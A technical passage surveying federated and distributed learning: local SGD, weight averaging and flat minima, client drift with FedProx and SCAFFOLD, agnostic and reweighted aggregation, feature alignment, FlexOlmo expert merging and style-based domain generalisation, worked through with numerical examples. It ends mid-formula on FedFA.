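Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network, estimates each small parameter adjustment from a random batch of examples. When several processors share the work, they can average their estimates after every step (parallel SGD), or each can take $H$ steps alone before they average their parameters (local SGD). Local SGD is essentially FedAvg with every participant drawing on the same dataset. Engineers adopted it to reduce communication, and some then noticed that it also improved test accuracy.

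Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, found that local SGD reached higher test accuracy than parallel SGD only when the step size was small and training went on long enough. They started from partly trained networks and used the step size that worked best for parallel SGD. Local SGD raised test accuracy by 1.1% on CIFAR-10 with 750 steps between averages, and by 0.3% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with 26 steps. In the first few passes through the data, local SGD did worse.

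This explains why some earlier researchers recommended switching to local SGD early in training and others recommended switching late. Switching early can leave the step size too large, and switching late leaves too little time to train with local SGD.

Gu and colleagues also propose a mechanism. Late in training, many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, like points along the floor of a valley. Noise from the random batches moves the parameters along this floor, partly at random and partly in a steady drift towards wider parts of the valley. In their mathematical approximation, taking more local steps strengthens the drift and leaves the random movement unchanged. They hypothesise that models in wider parts of the valley predict better, but their proof doesn't cover this.

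These gains are small, and the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. The experiments therefore show that averaging can help by itself, but they do not show that it helps on a new domain or when participants have different data.

### Which errors cancel

The case for new domains comes from Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They show that if $M$ models come from training runs of the same kind, the expected squared error of their average is approximately

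$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + \text{locality}$$

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance measures how much one model's prediction changes from run to run, and the covariance measures how much two models err in the same direction. The locality term grows with the distance between the models' parameters.

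Suppose the variance is 1 and there are ten models. If the covariance is 0.9, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, so averaging barely helps. If the covariance is 0.2, they add up to 0.28. Averaging therefore helps most when the models make different errors.

Averaging should also be more useful on unfamiliar inputs. Training constrains a model's predictions near the training data but much less elsewhere, so models that agree on familiar images can disagree on unfamiliar ones. Ramé and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions.

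Averaging doesn't reduce bias. If a spurious correlation runs through all the training data, every run will learn it, and so will the averaged model. Ramé and colleagues confirm this on coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training and the relation reverses in the test data. If all three hospitals in a consortium mark the X-rays of their sickest patients, averaging their models won't stop the averaged model from relying on the mark.

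The locality term reflects a further difficulty, which is that averaging two networks that compute the same function can produce one that computes a different function. For example, a network with two hidden units, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, outputs $x$ if it subtracts the second from the first. Swapping the two units changes the order of the parameters but not the output. However, averaging the original and swapped networks makes every parameter zero, so the averaged network always outputs 0. FedAvg makes such a mismatch much less likely by giving its participants a common starting point in every round.

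Ramé and colleagues therefore start every run from one pretrained network and vary settings such as the step size only mildly. They report better results than earlier methods on all the real-image datasets of DomainBed, a benchmark suite that tests models on a domain absent from training. *Model soups* (2022) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. Averaging several fine-tuned versions often gives a better model than picking the best one, and the averaged model takes no more computation to run than a single version. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) replaces the fixed average with a short search around it, guided by validation data, but still describes averaging as most useful when the models lie in the same low-loss region.

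All the training runs in Ramé and colleagues' analysis use the same source of data. Participants with different data should produce models with more varied errors, which helps, but each model is also biased towards the data it was trained on and may move further from the others. The formula assumes that all the models come from the same distribution of training runs, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

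### Do flat minima explain the benefit?

Another explanation is that averaging models from around the edge of a flat region of the loss tends to give a model nearer the region's centre. Flatness matters when the loss curve shifts between training data and new data. Suppose two models both have zero training loss, and moving a parameter by a distance $d$ raises the loss by $d^2$ for one and $100d^2$ for the other. If the loss curve on new data is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1, the flat model's loss rises to 0.01 and the sharp model's to 1.

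*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea by training one model centrally on several domains and averaging its parameters from every step between when the validation loss first stops falling and when it clearly rises. On five image benchmarks, each tested on domains left out of training, average accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 65.3% for the best earlier methods. The gain over ordinary training ranged from 1.6 points on one benchmark to 5.6 on DomainNet. This is good evidence that averaging helps on unseen domains, although the method uses a single training run on pooled data, with no separate participants.

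It is less clear that flatness is the reason. Cha and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss in a new domain, which consists of the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the model, a measure of how far the new domain differs from the training domains, and a term for the limited sample:

$$\text{loss on new domain} \;<\; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \gamma} L_{\text{train}}(\theta + \Delta) \;+\; \text{domain difference} \;+\; \text{sampling term}$$

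A flatter minimum can reduce the first term but not the domain difference. For a loss between 0 and 1, the domain difference reaches 1 when the new domain shares no inputs with the old ones. No photograph is identical to a sketch pixel for pixel, so for a model trained on photographs and tested on sketches, the limit is above 1 and is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

Ramé and colleagues raise this objection and add two based on experiments. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flatness directly, does worse than weight averaging on unseen domains. Combining the two helps when the test data resemble the training data, but not on new domains. Flatness can partly explain the first result, since Cha and colleagues measured flatter minima with weight averaging than with SAM. If flatness is what matters, it is harder to explain why combining the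 methods doesn't help on new domains.

More recent work further weakens the case for flatness as a general explanation. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that even for smooth, bowl-shaped (convex) losses, a flat minimum of the training loss can do badly on new data while a sharp one does as well as possible, and that SAM can end up at a solution that does badly. The proofs use constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studies grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to work on new data. It found that flatness wasn't necessary for that improvement, and that SAM brought the improvement on much sooner but couldn't reliably produce it. So far, the evidence that weight averaging improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why it does.

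### Client drift

The models discussed so far were all trained on the same data. When participants' data differ, local training moves each participant's model toward a different optimum, which researchers call client drift, and the average of these models may work poorly for the group.

Suppose participants A and B train a model with one parameter, $w$. A's loss is $w^2/2$ and B's is $9(w-1)^2/2$, so A's best value is 0 and B's is 1. B's loss rises nine times as steeply, because its data determine the parameter more precisely. The mean of the two losses is

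$$F(w) = \frac{w^2 + 9(w-1)^2}{4}$$

and its lowest point is $w = 0.9$, where it equals 0.225. A model trained on pooled data would end up there. If both participants train to completion and the server averages the results, it gets 0.5, and the mean loss is 0.625. The average treats the two optima alike, although a move away from 1 costs B much more than the same move away from 0 costs A. If both losses were equally steep, the average of the optima would be the pooled optimum, as it was for the three hospitals at the start, whose rounds approached 2.7.

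The number of local steps determines how far FedAvg drifts. Suppose each step moves the parameter by 0.1 times the slope of the local loss. After $H$ steps, A has multiplied its distance from 0 by $0.9^H$, and B has multiplied its distance from 1 by $0.1^H$. The rounds settle where averaging these two results changes nothing, at

$$w = \frac{1 - 0.1^H}{(1 - 0.9^H) + (1 - 0.1^H)}$$

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Mean loss |
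|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.709 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.606 | 0.442 |
| 50 | 0.501 | 0.622 |

More rounds don't correct the error, because these are the values FedAvg eventually settles at. More local steps per round make it settle faster. The distance to the final value shrinks by 50% each round with one step and by 83% with ten, though with ten the final value is wrong. Smaller steps reduce this error but require more rounds. With ten steps per round and a tenth of the step size, FedAvg settles at 0.865 instead of 0.606.

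This also limits how far Gu and colleagues' result applies to federated learning. They found that taking hundreds of training steps between averages helped, but their workers all had the same optimum. Participants with different data could lose more from drift than they gain from averaging less often.

FedProx, the method that *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) introduced, reduces drift by adding a penalty to each participant's loss for moving away from the model that the server sent, $w_t$:

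$$\text{local loss} + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|w - w_t\|^2$$

In the example, if both participants train to completion, the rounds settle at 0.643 with $\mu = 1$ and 0.833 with $\mu = 9$, instead of 0.5. The penalty also slows training. The distance to the final value shrinks by 70% per round with $\mu = 1$ and by 30% with $\mu = 9$. FedProx therefore reduces drift but slows training, much as taking fewer local steps does, although it also lets slow devices return partly finished work. The paper reports steadier training than with FedAvg when participants' data differ.

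*SCAFFOLD* (2019) instead corrects the direction of each local step. At the pooled optimum of 0.9, the slope of A's loss is 0.9 and the slope of B's is −0.9. These average to zero, but each participant's local steps follow its own slope and so move away from the optimum. SCAFFOLD has each participant subtract an estimate of its own slope and add an estimate of the average slope. If the estimates are exact at the optimum, A's corrected slope is $w - 0.9$ and B's is $9(w-1) + 0.9 = 9(w - 0.9)$. Both are zero at 0.9, so once the participants are there, further local steps don't move them apart. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) calls these exact corrections the ideal control variates.

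Nobody knows the slopes at the optimum in advance, so participants estimate them from their own training and update the estimates every round. Each participant must store its correction between rounds, which a hospital can do but a phone that trains only once cannot. SCAFFOLD becomes FedAvg when all the corrections are set to zero.

FedProx and SCAFFOLD are both designed to bring the joint model closer to the optimum for the pooled data. Neither uses information about domains outside the group, so at best they match the result of pooling the data.

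### Seeking flatness when participants differ

Caldarola (2024), in *Advancing Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Real-world Vision Applications*, connects drift with flatness. She trained models on CIFAR-100 for 20,000 rounds while varying how much the participants' labels differed. In the most extreme split, each participant had images of only one class, and the joint model tended to favour a different participant's class each round. Federated models trained on such different data usually ended in sharp minima, which she considers a plausible explanation for their poor accuracy. To address this, she has each participant train with SAM and the server average models across rounds as well as across participants. These experiments split one collection of photographs by label, so they test accuracy on the participants' overall distribution, not on a new domain.

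SAM chooses each step by first moving the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When a participant does this, it uses its own loss. *Gradient Compression May Hurt Generalization* (2026) gives the local and global versions of this movement, with $\rho$ for its length, $F_i$ for participant $i$'s loss and $F$ for the joint loss:

$$\epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{\nabla F_i(w)}{\|\nabla F_i(w)\|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla F(w)}{\|\nabla F(w)\|}$$

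The two can point in opposite directions. At $w = 0.5$ in the example above, A's loss rises as $w$ increases, while the joint loss rises as $w$ decreases. A would therefore test for sharpness on the side where the joint loss is lower. *FedNSAM* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) and *FedVSSAM* (2026) both address this mismatch between local and global flatness. Given the doubts about flatness as an explanation, a method that resolves the mismatch still needs testing on domains from which no participant has data.

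### Combining predictions instead of parameters

The parties could also keep their models separate and average the predictions, which is known as ensembling. Ramé and colleagues show that ensembling and weight averaging give nearly the same predictions when the models' parameters are close enough. For linear models, the predictions are identical. An ensemble doesn't need a common starting point, and in the example with swapped units it would correctly give $x$. The parties can even use different kinds of model. But every prediction requires running every participant's model, whereas a weight average takes no more compute to run than a single model.

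In *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019) compare merging, which trains one model on the pooled data, with ensembling, which averages models trained separately on each study. They assume linear models and medical studies in which a predictor's effect on the outcome varies randomly between studies. The test is on a new study with its own random effects, so it measures performance on a party that wasn't in training. They prove that merging is better when the effects vary little between studies and ensembling is better when they vary a lot.

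The change happens at a particular level of variation. For one predictor, many studies with $n$ observations each and equal weights, it approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{(n-2)\,v}$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcome and $v$ the variance of the predictor. If both equal 1 and each study has 50 observations, ensembling wins once the variance of the effect between studies exceeds 1/48, or about 0.021. With 500 observations per study, the threshold falls to 0.002. Large studies can estimate their own effects well, so they have less to gain from merging.

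The example of client drift shows why pooling can do worse than plain averaging. The pooled optimum of 0.9 gives B's value nine times the weight of A's, which minimises the mean loss of A and B. But the plain average can be better for a new participant C. If the values of A, B and C are all random draws from a wider population with variance $\sigma^2$, the variation in A's and B's values contributes $(0.1^2 + 0.9^2)\sigma^2 = 0.82\sigma^2$ to the pooled model's expected squared error at C, but only $0.5\sigma^2$ to that of the plain average. Noise in A's imprecise estimate affects the plain average more. If that estimate has a noise variance of $s$ and B's has $s/9$, noise contributes $0.28s$ to the error of the plain average and $0.1s$ to that of the pooled model. The plain average is therefore better for C whenever $\sigma^2$ is above about $0.56s$.

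So the same averaging can be harmful drift for the participants and an improvement for a newcomer. This requires the parties to differ in how outcomes depend on inputs. If the same rule is correct everywhere and only the inputs differ, the pooled model makes better use of the data than the averaged one. Measuring drift only by the participants' average loss doesn't distinguish these cases.

Guan and colleagues also ran simulations with four training studies and four test studies of 40 observations each. For neural networks, the better approach switched from merging to ensembling at about the same level of variation between studies as for linear models. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, this switch never happened within the range tested, although they also predicted poorly throughout. When the studies varied a great deal, every method did badly and ensembles were only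 slightly better. Ensembling reduces the damage from differences between parties, but parties can't use it to work out what the effect will be in a new study.

They then predicted women's cholesterol from bacterial genes in stool samples. When they split one Chinese study into five parts, four for training and one for testing, the estimated variation was far below the threshold and merging gave the lower error. When they trained on the Chinese study and a European one and tested on a third, the estimate was above the threshold and ensembling did better. The formula predicted the better method both times. But the third study had only 32 samples from 13 women, and two training studies give only a very rough estimate of how much studies vary.

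Multi-study stacking uses regression to choose the weights in an ensemble. Each study trains its own model, and every model then predicts the outcomes in every study. The regression finds the weighted combination of predictions that best fits the actual outcomes in all the studies, usually with no negative weights. This gives more weight to models that predict well beyond their own study's patients. Since a model usually predicts better on the data it was trained on than on new data, the regression can leave out each model's predictions for its own study. In a federation, each hospital could run the other hospitals' models on its own patients and share only the summary figures that the regression needs. Stacking thus makes testing by other parties part of building the model, but with few studies it can easily fit the weights to chance differences between them.

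### Language models assembled from separately trained parts

Frequently averaging large language models requires a lot of communication, so researchers have sought ways to combine parts that different parties train mostly on their own. Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues proposed an early method in *ColD Fusion* (2022). Contributors fine-tune a shared model on different tasks, the server averages their parameters, and the average becomes the next shared model. The method resembles FedAvg, with different tasks in place of different hospitals or phones.

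*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines separately trained parts of a model without averaging them. It uses a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers contain several alternative blocks (experts) and a small component called a router chooses which of them process each token (a short piece of text). It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens from the web. Each data owner copies the public model's feedforward blocks, places the copy beside the frozen original and trains only the copy and its part of the router, on 50 billion tokens. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the experts remain compatible and can be joined without further training, even though the owners never exchange data or updates. Taking an expert out later removes that owner's data from the model.

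The researchers used seven datasets to represent different data owners: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Their fullest comparison of methods used a version with mathematics, code and educational text. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers eight groups of benchmarks.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
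| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Average of parameters | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Weighted average of predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Central training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Central training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

Plain parameter averaging did worse than the mathematics model alone. Shi and colleagues think this is because training on entirely separate datasets made the models diverge too much. Their own method also depended on keeping the experts close. In a version without the other aids to routing, removing the frozen public model as an anchor lowered the average score from 44.4 to 38.8.

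Comparing FlexOlmo with central training is the most relevant test of whether combining separately trained models adds anything. When both used all the data, the centrally trained model scored 3.7 points higher, though it used twice the computation. With equal computation, FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher, but the central model was trained on only half the data. Separate training therefore kept most of the benefit of pooling the data but did not clearly improve on it.

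With all seven collections, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for averaged predictions. The abstract reports a 41% gain over the public model, but the gain is 24% when calculated from these averages and 30% from those in the smaller comparison. Much of the gain in the smaller comparison comes from mathematics and code, where the public model was very weak. Across the other six groups, the average rose from 47.7 to 52.4. FlexOlmo is also larger than the public model, with 20 billion parameters active at a time in its full version, so the two differ in more than their data.

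In another test, the researchers added mathematics and code experts to a stronger base model. The combined model averaged 52.8, while OLMo-2 7B, a conventional model trained further from the same base with the same amount of computation, averaged 49.8. Running the combined model took 2.5 times as much computation.

Most of this evidence measures performance on contributors' domains or general ability. On nine multiple-choice tests, FlexOlmo scored 71.0 and the public model 68.4, even though each of the three specialised models scored below the public one. That is some evidence that experts can help outside their own subjects. However, the tests cover general knowledge and reasoning, which the public web text already contains, so they don't measure performance on a new domain. Removing the news expert comes closer to testing performance on an absent party's domain. The quality of generated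 news fell while other tasks hardly changed, so the remaining experts didn't fully make up for the missing one.

Later work has used the method and examined when it helps. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies mixtures of experts to post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into a useful assistant. *KALAVAI* (2026) proposes a quantitative model for predicting when merging independently trained specialists will work. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) studies contributors who fine-tune a shared model with a small number of added parameters. Its method outperformed existing ones across varied language tasks, with the largest gains where the contributors' tasks were closely related. Those gains were on the contributors' own tasks, and contributors with closely related tasks add the least variety for a newcomer.

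## How do methods designed for unseen domains work?

FedProx and SCAFFOLD are designed to match the performance of a model trained on pooled data, but even that model can fail at a hospital that uses a scanner no participant has. Because nobody has data from the new domain during training, any method for generalising to it must assume something about how it relates to the participants' domains. For example, a method might assume that the new domain is a mixture of the participants' domains, or that it differs from them only in style. If the assumption is wrong, the method may perform no better than FedAvg, or even worse.

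*Federated Domain Generalization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts these methods into four groups by whether they align features, manipulate data, change local training or change how the server combines models. Many methods do several of these. The methods also differ in what participants must reveal, because the centralised methods that inspired them usually need data from several domains in one place.

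### Giving more weight to the participants the model serves worst

FedAvg minimises the average loss, weighted by how much data each participant has. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, consider this risky because the model's later users may not resemble that average. A keyboard model trained mainly on expensive phones, for instance, would learn from mostly technical users and then serve a mostly non-technical public. They propose to minimise the loss on the worst possible mixture of participants:

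$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_{k} \lambda_k L_k(w), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

Here $L_k$ is participant $k$'s average loss and $\lambda_k$ is its weight in the mixture. The method assumes that the new domain is a mixture of the participants' domains in unknown proportions. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the participant with the highest loss, so the aim is the same as in multi-distribution learning.

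In each round, participants report their losses and the slopes of those losses. The server changes the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss. It also raises each weight in proportion to that participant's loss, then adjusts the weights so that they again add up to 1 and none is negative.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the best values for hospitals A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4, and each hospital's loss is the squared distance from its best value. With equal weights, the optimum is 1.67 and the losses are 2.78, 0.44 and 5.44. If the server adds 0.03 times each hospital's loss to its weight, then subtracts an equal amount from each weight so that they still sum to 1, the weights become 0.33, 0.26 and 0.41 and the optimum moves to 1.90. Another step gives weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45 and an optimum of 2.01. Eventually B's weight reaches zero, A and C have half each, and the parameter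 settles at 2, where A and C both have a loss of 4.

So far the method has worked as intended, lowering C's loss from 5.44 to 4 while raising the losses for A and B. But suppose some of C's labels are random, which adds a fixed amount to C's loss that no model can remove.

| Loss from C's noise | Weights of A, B and C | Joint value | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
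| 8 | 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 16 | 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 16 |

If C's labels are noisy enough, C gets all the weight, and the joint model is C's own best model. Compared with equal weighting, C's loss falls by 5.44, while A's rises by 13.2 and B's by 8.6. Equal weighting would keep the parameter at 1.67 however noisy C's labels were. A server that receives only the losses can't distinguish a participant for which the model performs poorly from one with bad labels.

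The same thing happens in the example that Mohri and colleagues use to argue for their method. One participant's examples all have label 1, and the other's labels are coin flips. Ordinary training gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and agnostic training gives it 1/2. This lowers the loss for the participant with random labels from 0.84 to 0.69, which proves that ordinary training can have a higher worst-case loss even with unlimited data. It also raises the other participant's loss from 0.29 to 0.69, so the model does no better than random guessing on labels that are always 1.

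Their algorithm can limit this by subtracting a penalty, $\mu \sum_k (\lambda_k - q_k)^2 / q_k$, from the quantity that the weights maximise, where $q_k$ is participant $k$'s share of the data. With equal shares and $\mu = 8$, the penalty lowers the joint value in the noisiest case above from 4 to 2.36. But when C has no noise, it also lowers the joint value from 2 to 1.79, which removes most of the correction in C's favour.

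Mohri and colleagues derived the penalty from sampling error. Their bound for a given mixture effectively divides the total number of examples by one plus the sum in the penalty. For the three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 scans, putting all the weight on the smallest makes this divisor 10, so the 1,000 scans count as only 100. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), which adapts the method to FedAvg, points out that the bound is loose for phones because each typically has only a few hundred examples. When there are many phones, Mohri and colleagues recommend grouping them into larger domains.

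The groups can also cut across participants, for example by sex or by diagnosis at each hospital. Group-robust training minimises the worst loss over such groups. Mohri and colleagues argue that this stops training from sacrificing one group to fit the others, but that it can't correct biased labels. Besides its update, each participant reveals one loss per group and, in the FedAvg version, the number of examples used to compute it.

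For a domain that isn't a mixture of the participants' domains, the bound includes an extra term that grows with the domain's distance from the nearest mixture. This term can be so large that the bound is uninformative, as with photographs and sketches.

### Comparing the joint model with local ones

Generalisation adjustment also reweights participants, but it doesn't use their losses directly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Generalization Adjustment*, start from the objection that training separately within each domain can't guarantee good performance on a new one. Their method compares the joint model with the model that each participant has just trained:

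$$G_k = L_k(w_{\text{joint}}) - L_k(w_k)$$

Participants with an above-average gap $G_k$ get more weight in the next round, and the others get less. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way of reducing the variance between participants. The assumption is that a model with a similar shortfall for every participant will also have a similar shortfall in a new domain. That is plausible if the new domain resembles those of the participants, but similar shortfalls among the participants don't guarantee it. Each participant reveals one additional number per round.

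Using gaps reduces the problem of capture. In the example, C's gap at 1.67 is 5.44 however noisy its data are, because noise adds equally to the loss at 1.67 and to the loss of C's own best model. However, a large network can memorise random labels. If C's local model does so and C measures the gap on its training data, the local loss is close to zero and the gap includes the noise. Measuring gaps on held-out data would prevent this.

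Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *FedRD*, extend this idea to participants whose models improve at different rates. Their server gives participant $k$ of $N$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1-\beta_k}{N-1} + \frac{\gamma_k}{\sum_j \gamma_j}\right)$$

The server measures how far each participant's parameters in an early layer have moved from the joint model's, and sets $\beta_k$ to participant $k$'s share of the total. Wang and colleagues chose an early layer because such layers seem to capture style more than content. $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the previous joint model's loss and the new local model's loss, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Participants also give extra weight to scarce classes during local training. The loss gap is the only extra number a participant sends, since the server can calculate the distances from the parameters it receives.

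The two halves of the formula can offset each other. Suppose one of three participants has moved twice as far as each of the others, so the first half gives it a weight of 0.25 and the others 0.375 each. If its gap is about 1.1 and the others' gaps are zero, the second half gives it 0.43 and the others 0.29 each. The final weights are almost equal, at 0.34 for that participant and 0.33 for each of the others. It's also unclear whether the formula helps participants that learn slowly, as Wang and colleagues intend, because local training that hardly lowers the loss produces a small gap and therefore less weight.

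The FedRD paper tests the method on four image benchmarks, leaving one domain out of training each time. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, FedRD's average accuracy was 71.5%. When the published scores are averaged across domains, FedRD leads the best rival by 2.3 points on PACS and by about 1, 0.5 and 0.05 points on the other three benchmarks. Removing the new weighting lowered accuracy on PACS to 66.9%, but that version's scores are almost identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for plain FedAvg with less local training. Either the extra weight on scarce classes does nothing by itself, or the comparison contains an error.

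### Keeping the changes that participants agree on

A correlation that holds at one hospital and reverses at another should push the parameters in opposite directions, but averaging the participants' changes hides this disagreement. Suppose three participants change one parameter by +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, and another by +0.9, −0.1 and −0.2. Both averages are +0.2, but the second parameter increases only because one participant outweighs the other two.

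FedGMA, short for gradient-masked averaging, shrinks changes of the second kind. For each parameter $j$, the server calculates how far the signs of the participants' changes $\Delta_{kj}$ agree:

$$A_j = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sign}(\Delta_{kj})\right|$$

If $A_j$ reaches a chosen threshold, the server applies the average change in full. Otherwise, it multiplies the change by $A_j$. In the example, the first parameter has an agreement of 1 and moves by 0.2. The second has an agreement of 1/3, so it moves by only 0.067 if the threshold is 0.4 or more.

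The assumption is that whatever improves the model for every participant will also improve it in unseen domains. This fails when all participants share a misleading pattern, such as marks on the sickest patients' X-rays, because their updates will all reinforce it. The mask can also remove useful knowledge that only one participant has, such as how to recognise a disease that the others rarely see.

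Agreement is also weak evidence in a small group. If the signs were random, three participants would all agree 25% of the time, and ten would about 0.2% of the time. A consortium of three hospitals therefore gets much less from the mask than a large federation could.

Participants send nothing beyond their ordinary updates. But some federations use cryptography to show the server only the sum of all updates, and the server can't recover the signs of individual updates from that sum. Participants in those federations would also have to submit their signs, to be summed separately.

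### Learning features that look alike everywhere

Many networks consist of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. If hospital A's scans produce different features from hospital B's, the classifier may learn rules that work for only one hospital. Methods for invariant representations train the encoder so that domains are hard to tell apart by their features. These methods rely on such features also existing in the new domain and having the same relation to the label there.

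Making the overall distribution of features identical across participants can reduce accuracy when their mixes of labels differ. Suppose half the scans at one hospital show a disease and only 10% do at another. If their features have the same distribution, the classifier must flag the same share of scans at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40%. Methods therefore often align features separately for each class.

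Nguyen, Torr and Lim's FedSR (2022) uses two penalties. Its encoder turns each input $x$ into a probability distribution over features $z$, and each participant minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z \mid y)\big)$$

The term with $\alpha$ pulls all features towards zero, so that the participants' features occupy the same region. In the last term, $r(z \mid y)$ is a reference distribution for images with label $y$, and KL measures how far an image's features are from it. For two normal distributions with variance 1, KL is half the squared distance between their means. If an image's feature has a mean of 3 and the reference mean for its class is 1, the penalty is 2. If the feature's mean were also 1, the penalty would be zero and the feature would carry no information about the image except its class.

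FedSR discourages the encoder from recording details such as a scanner's background shade unless they help to predict the label. The encoder can still record a misleading detail if that detail predicts the label for every participant. The server averages models as in FedAvg, and participants send only trained parameters.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Domain Generalization*, align features by competition between networks. In their method, FedADG, a generator produces artificial features from random numbers and a class label. A discriminator tries to tell these from the features of real images in the same class, and gives a score near 1 to features that it takes to be artificial. The encoder learns to make real features pass for artificial ones by minimising

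$$0.85\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - D(h \mid y))^2\big] + 0.15 \times \text{classification loss}$$

where $h$ is an image's features and $D$ the discriminator's score. If the score is 0.2, the squared term is 0.64, and if the score is 0.9, it is only 0.01. Because all participants start each round with the same generator, they pull their features towards a common reference without comparing them directly. The server averages the encoder, classifier and generator, while each discriminator stays with its participant.

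The choice of reference strongly affects accuracy. Average accuracy on PACS's unseen domains was 58.0% with a fixed normal distribution in place of the generator. With the generator, it was 74.5% on a small network and 82.3% on a larger one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned reference lying near the centre of the participants' features, so the encoder distorts them less. It is less clear why the reference should move there, since the generator's loss, as printed, rewards it for producing features that the discriminator classifies as artificial.

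Zhang and colleagues rate FedADG's privacy as highly as FedAvg's because only parameters leave the participants. However, participants also upload an extra network designed to produce features for any given class. A curious server could learn more about a participant's data from this network than from the encoder and classifier.

Another approach is to recognise inputs for which the shared features may not work. In Liao, Liu and colleagues' *FOOGD* (2024), each participant trains a score model alongside the main model. The score model estimates how steeply the log of the features' probability density rises at each point. For a standard normal distribution, the slope's size equals the distance from the centre, so it is 1 for a typical point and 6 for a very unusual one. A large value suggests that an image belongs to none of the known classes, and a hospital could pass such images to a doctor.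 Participants upload both models, and the score models give the server an estimate of how each participant's features are distributed.

### Sharing or simulating style

If the new domain differs mainly in appearance, participants can prepare for it by training on restyled versions of their own images. FedDG, which Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced for medical images in 2021, does this with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave and mostly reflect brightness and contrast, while the phases give its position and carry more of the image's structure.

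A row of four pixels shows the effect. At hospital A, the brightness values are 10, 20, 10, 20, and at hospital B they are 80, 40, 80, 40. If A keeps its phases and takes B's amplitudes, its row becomes 40, 80, 40, 80. The pattern is still dark, light, dark, light, but its brightness and contrast are B's. Mixing the amplitudes gives intermediate styles:

$$\text{new amplitude} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{own amplitude} + \lambda \times \text{other amplitude}$$

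With $\lambda = 0.5$, the row becomes 25, 50, 25, 50. FedDG mixes only the low frequencies of real images, which preserves fine detail. Participants send amplitude spectra from their images to a shared collection and use the others' spectra to restyle their own images during training. After learning from the original images, the model must also do well on the restyled ones, which simulates the move to a new domain. The server then averages the models as usual.

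This exposes more information than any other method here, because the spectra come directly from individual images. Zhang, Lei and colleagues object that the spectra contain enough information about the classes to train a classifier, although they were promoting a competing method. Huang and colleagues also say that this kind of sharing could count as a breach of privacy and that it increases communication. Blending styles also assumes that style doesn't affect the right answer. That is usually true of brightness differences between scanners, but not if doctors use the brightness of tissue to make the diagnosis.

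Zhou and Konukoglu (2023), in *FedFA*, simulate new styles from summary statistics. Each layer of an image network contains many channels, which respond to different visual patterns. For every image, a participant calculates each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it sends running averages of these to the server with its model. The server calculates how much each channel's averages vary between participants and returns a factor $\gamma$ that is larger for channels that vary more. Participants then randomly change their features during training:

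$$\hat{X} = \hat{\sigma}\,\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma} + \hat{\mu}$$

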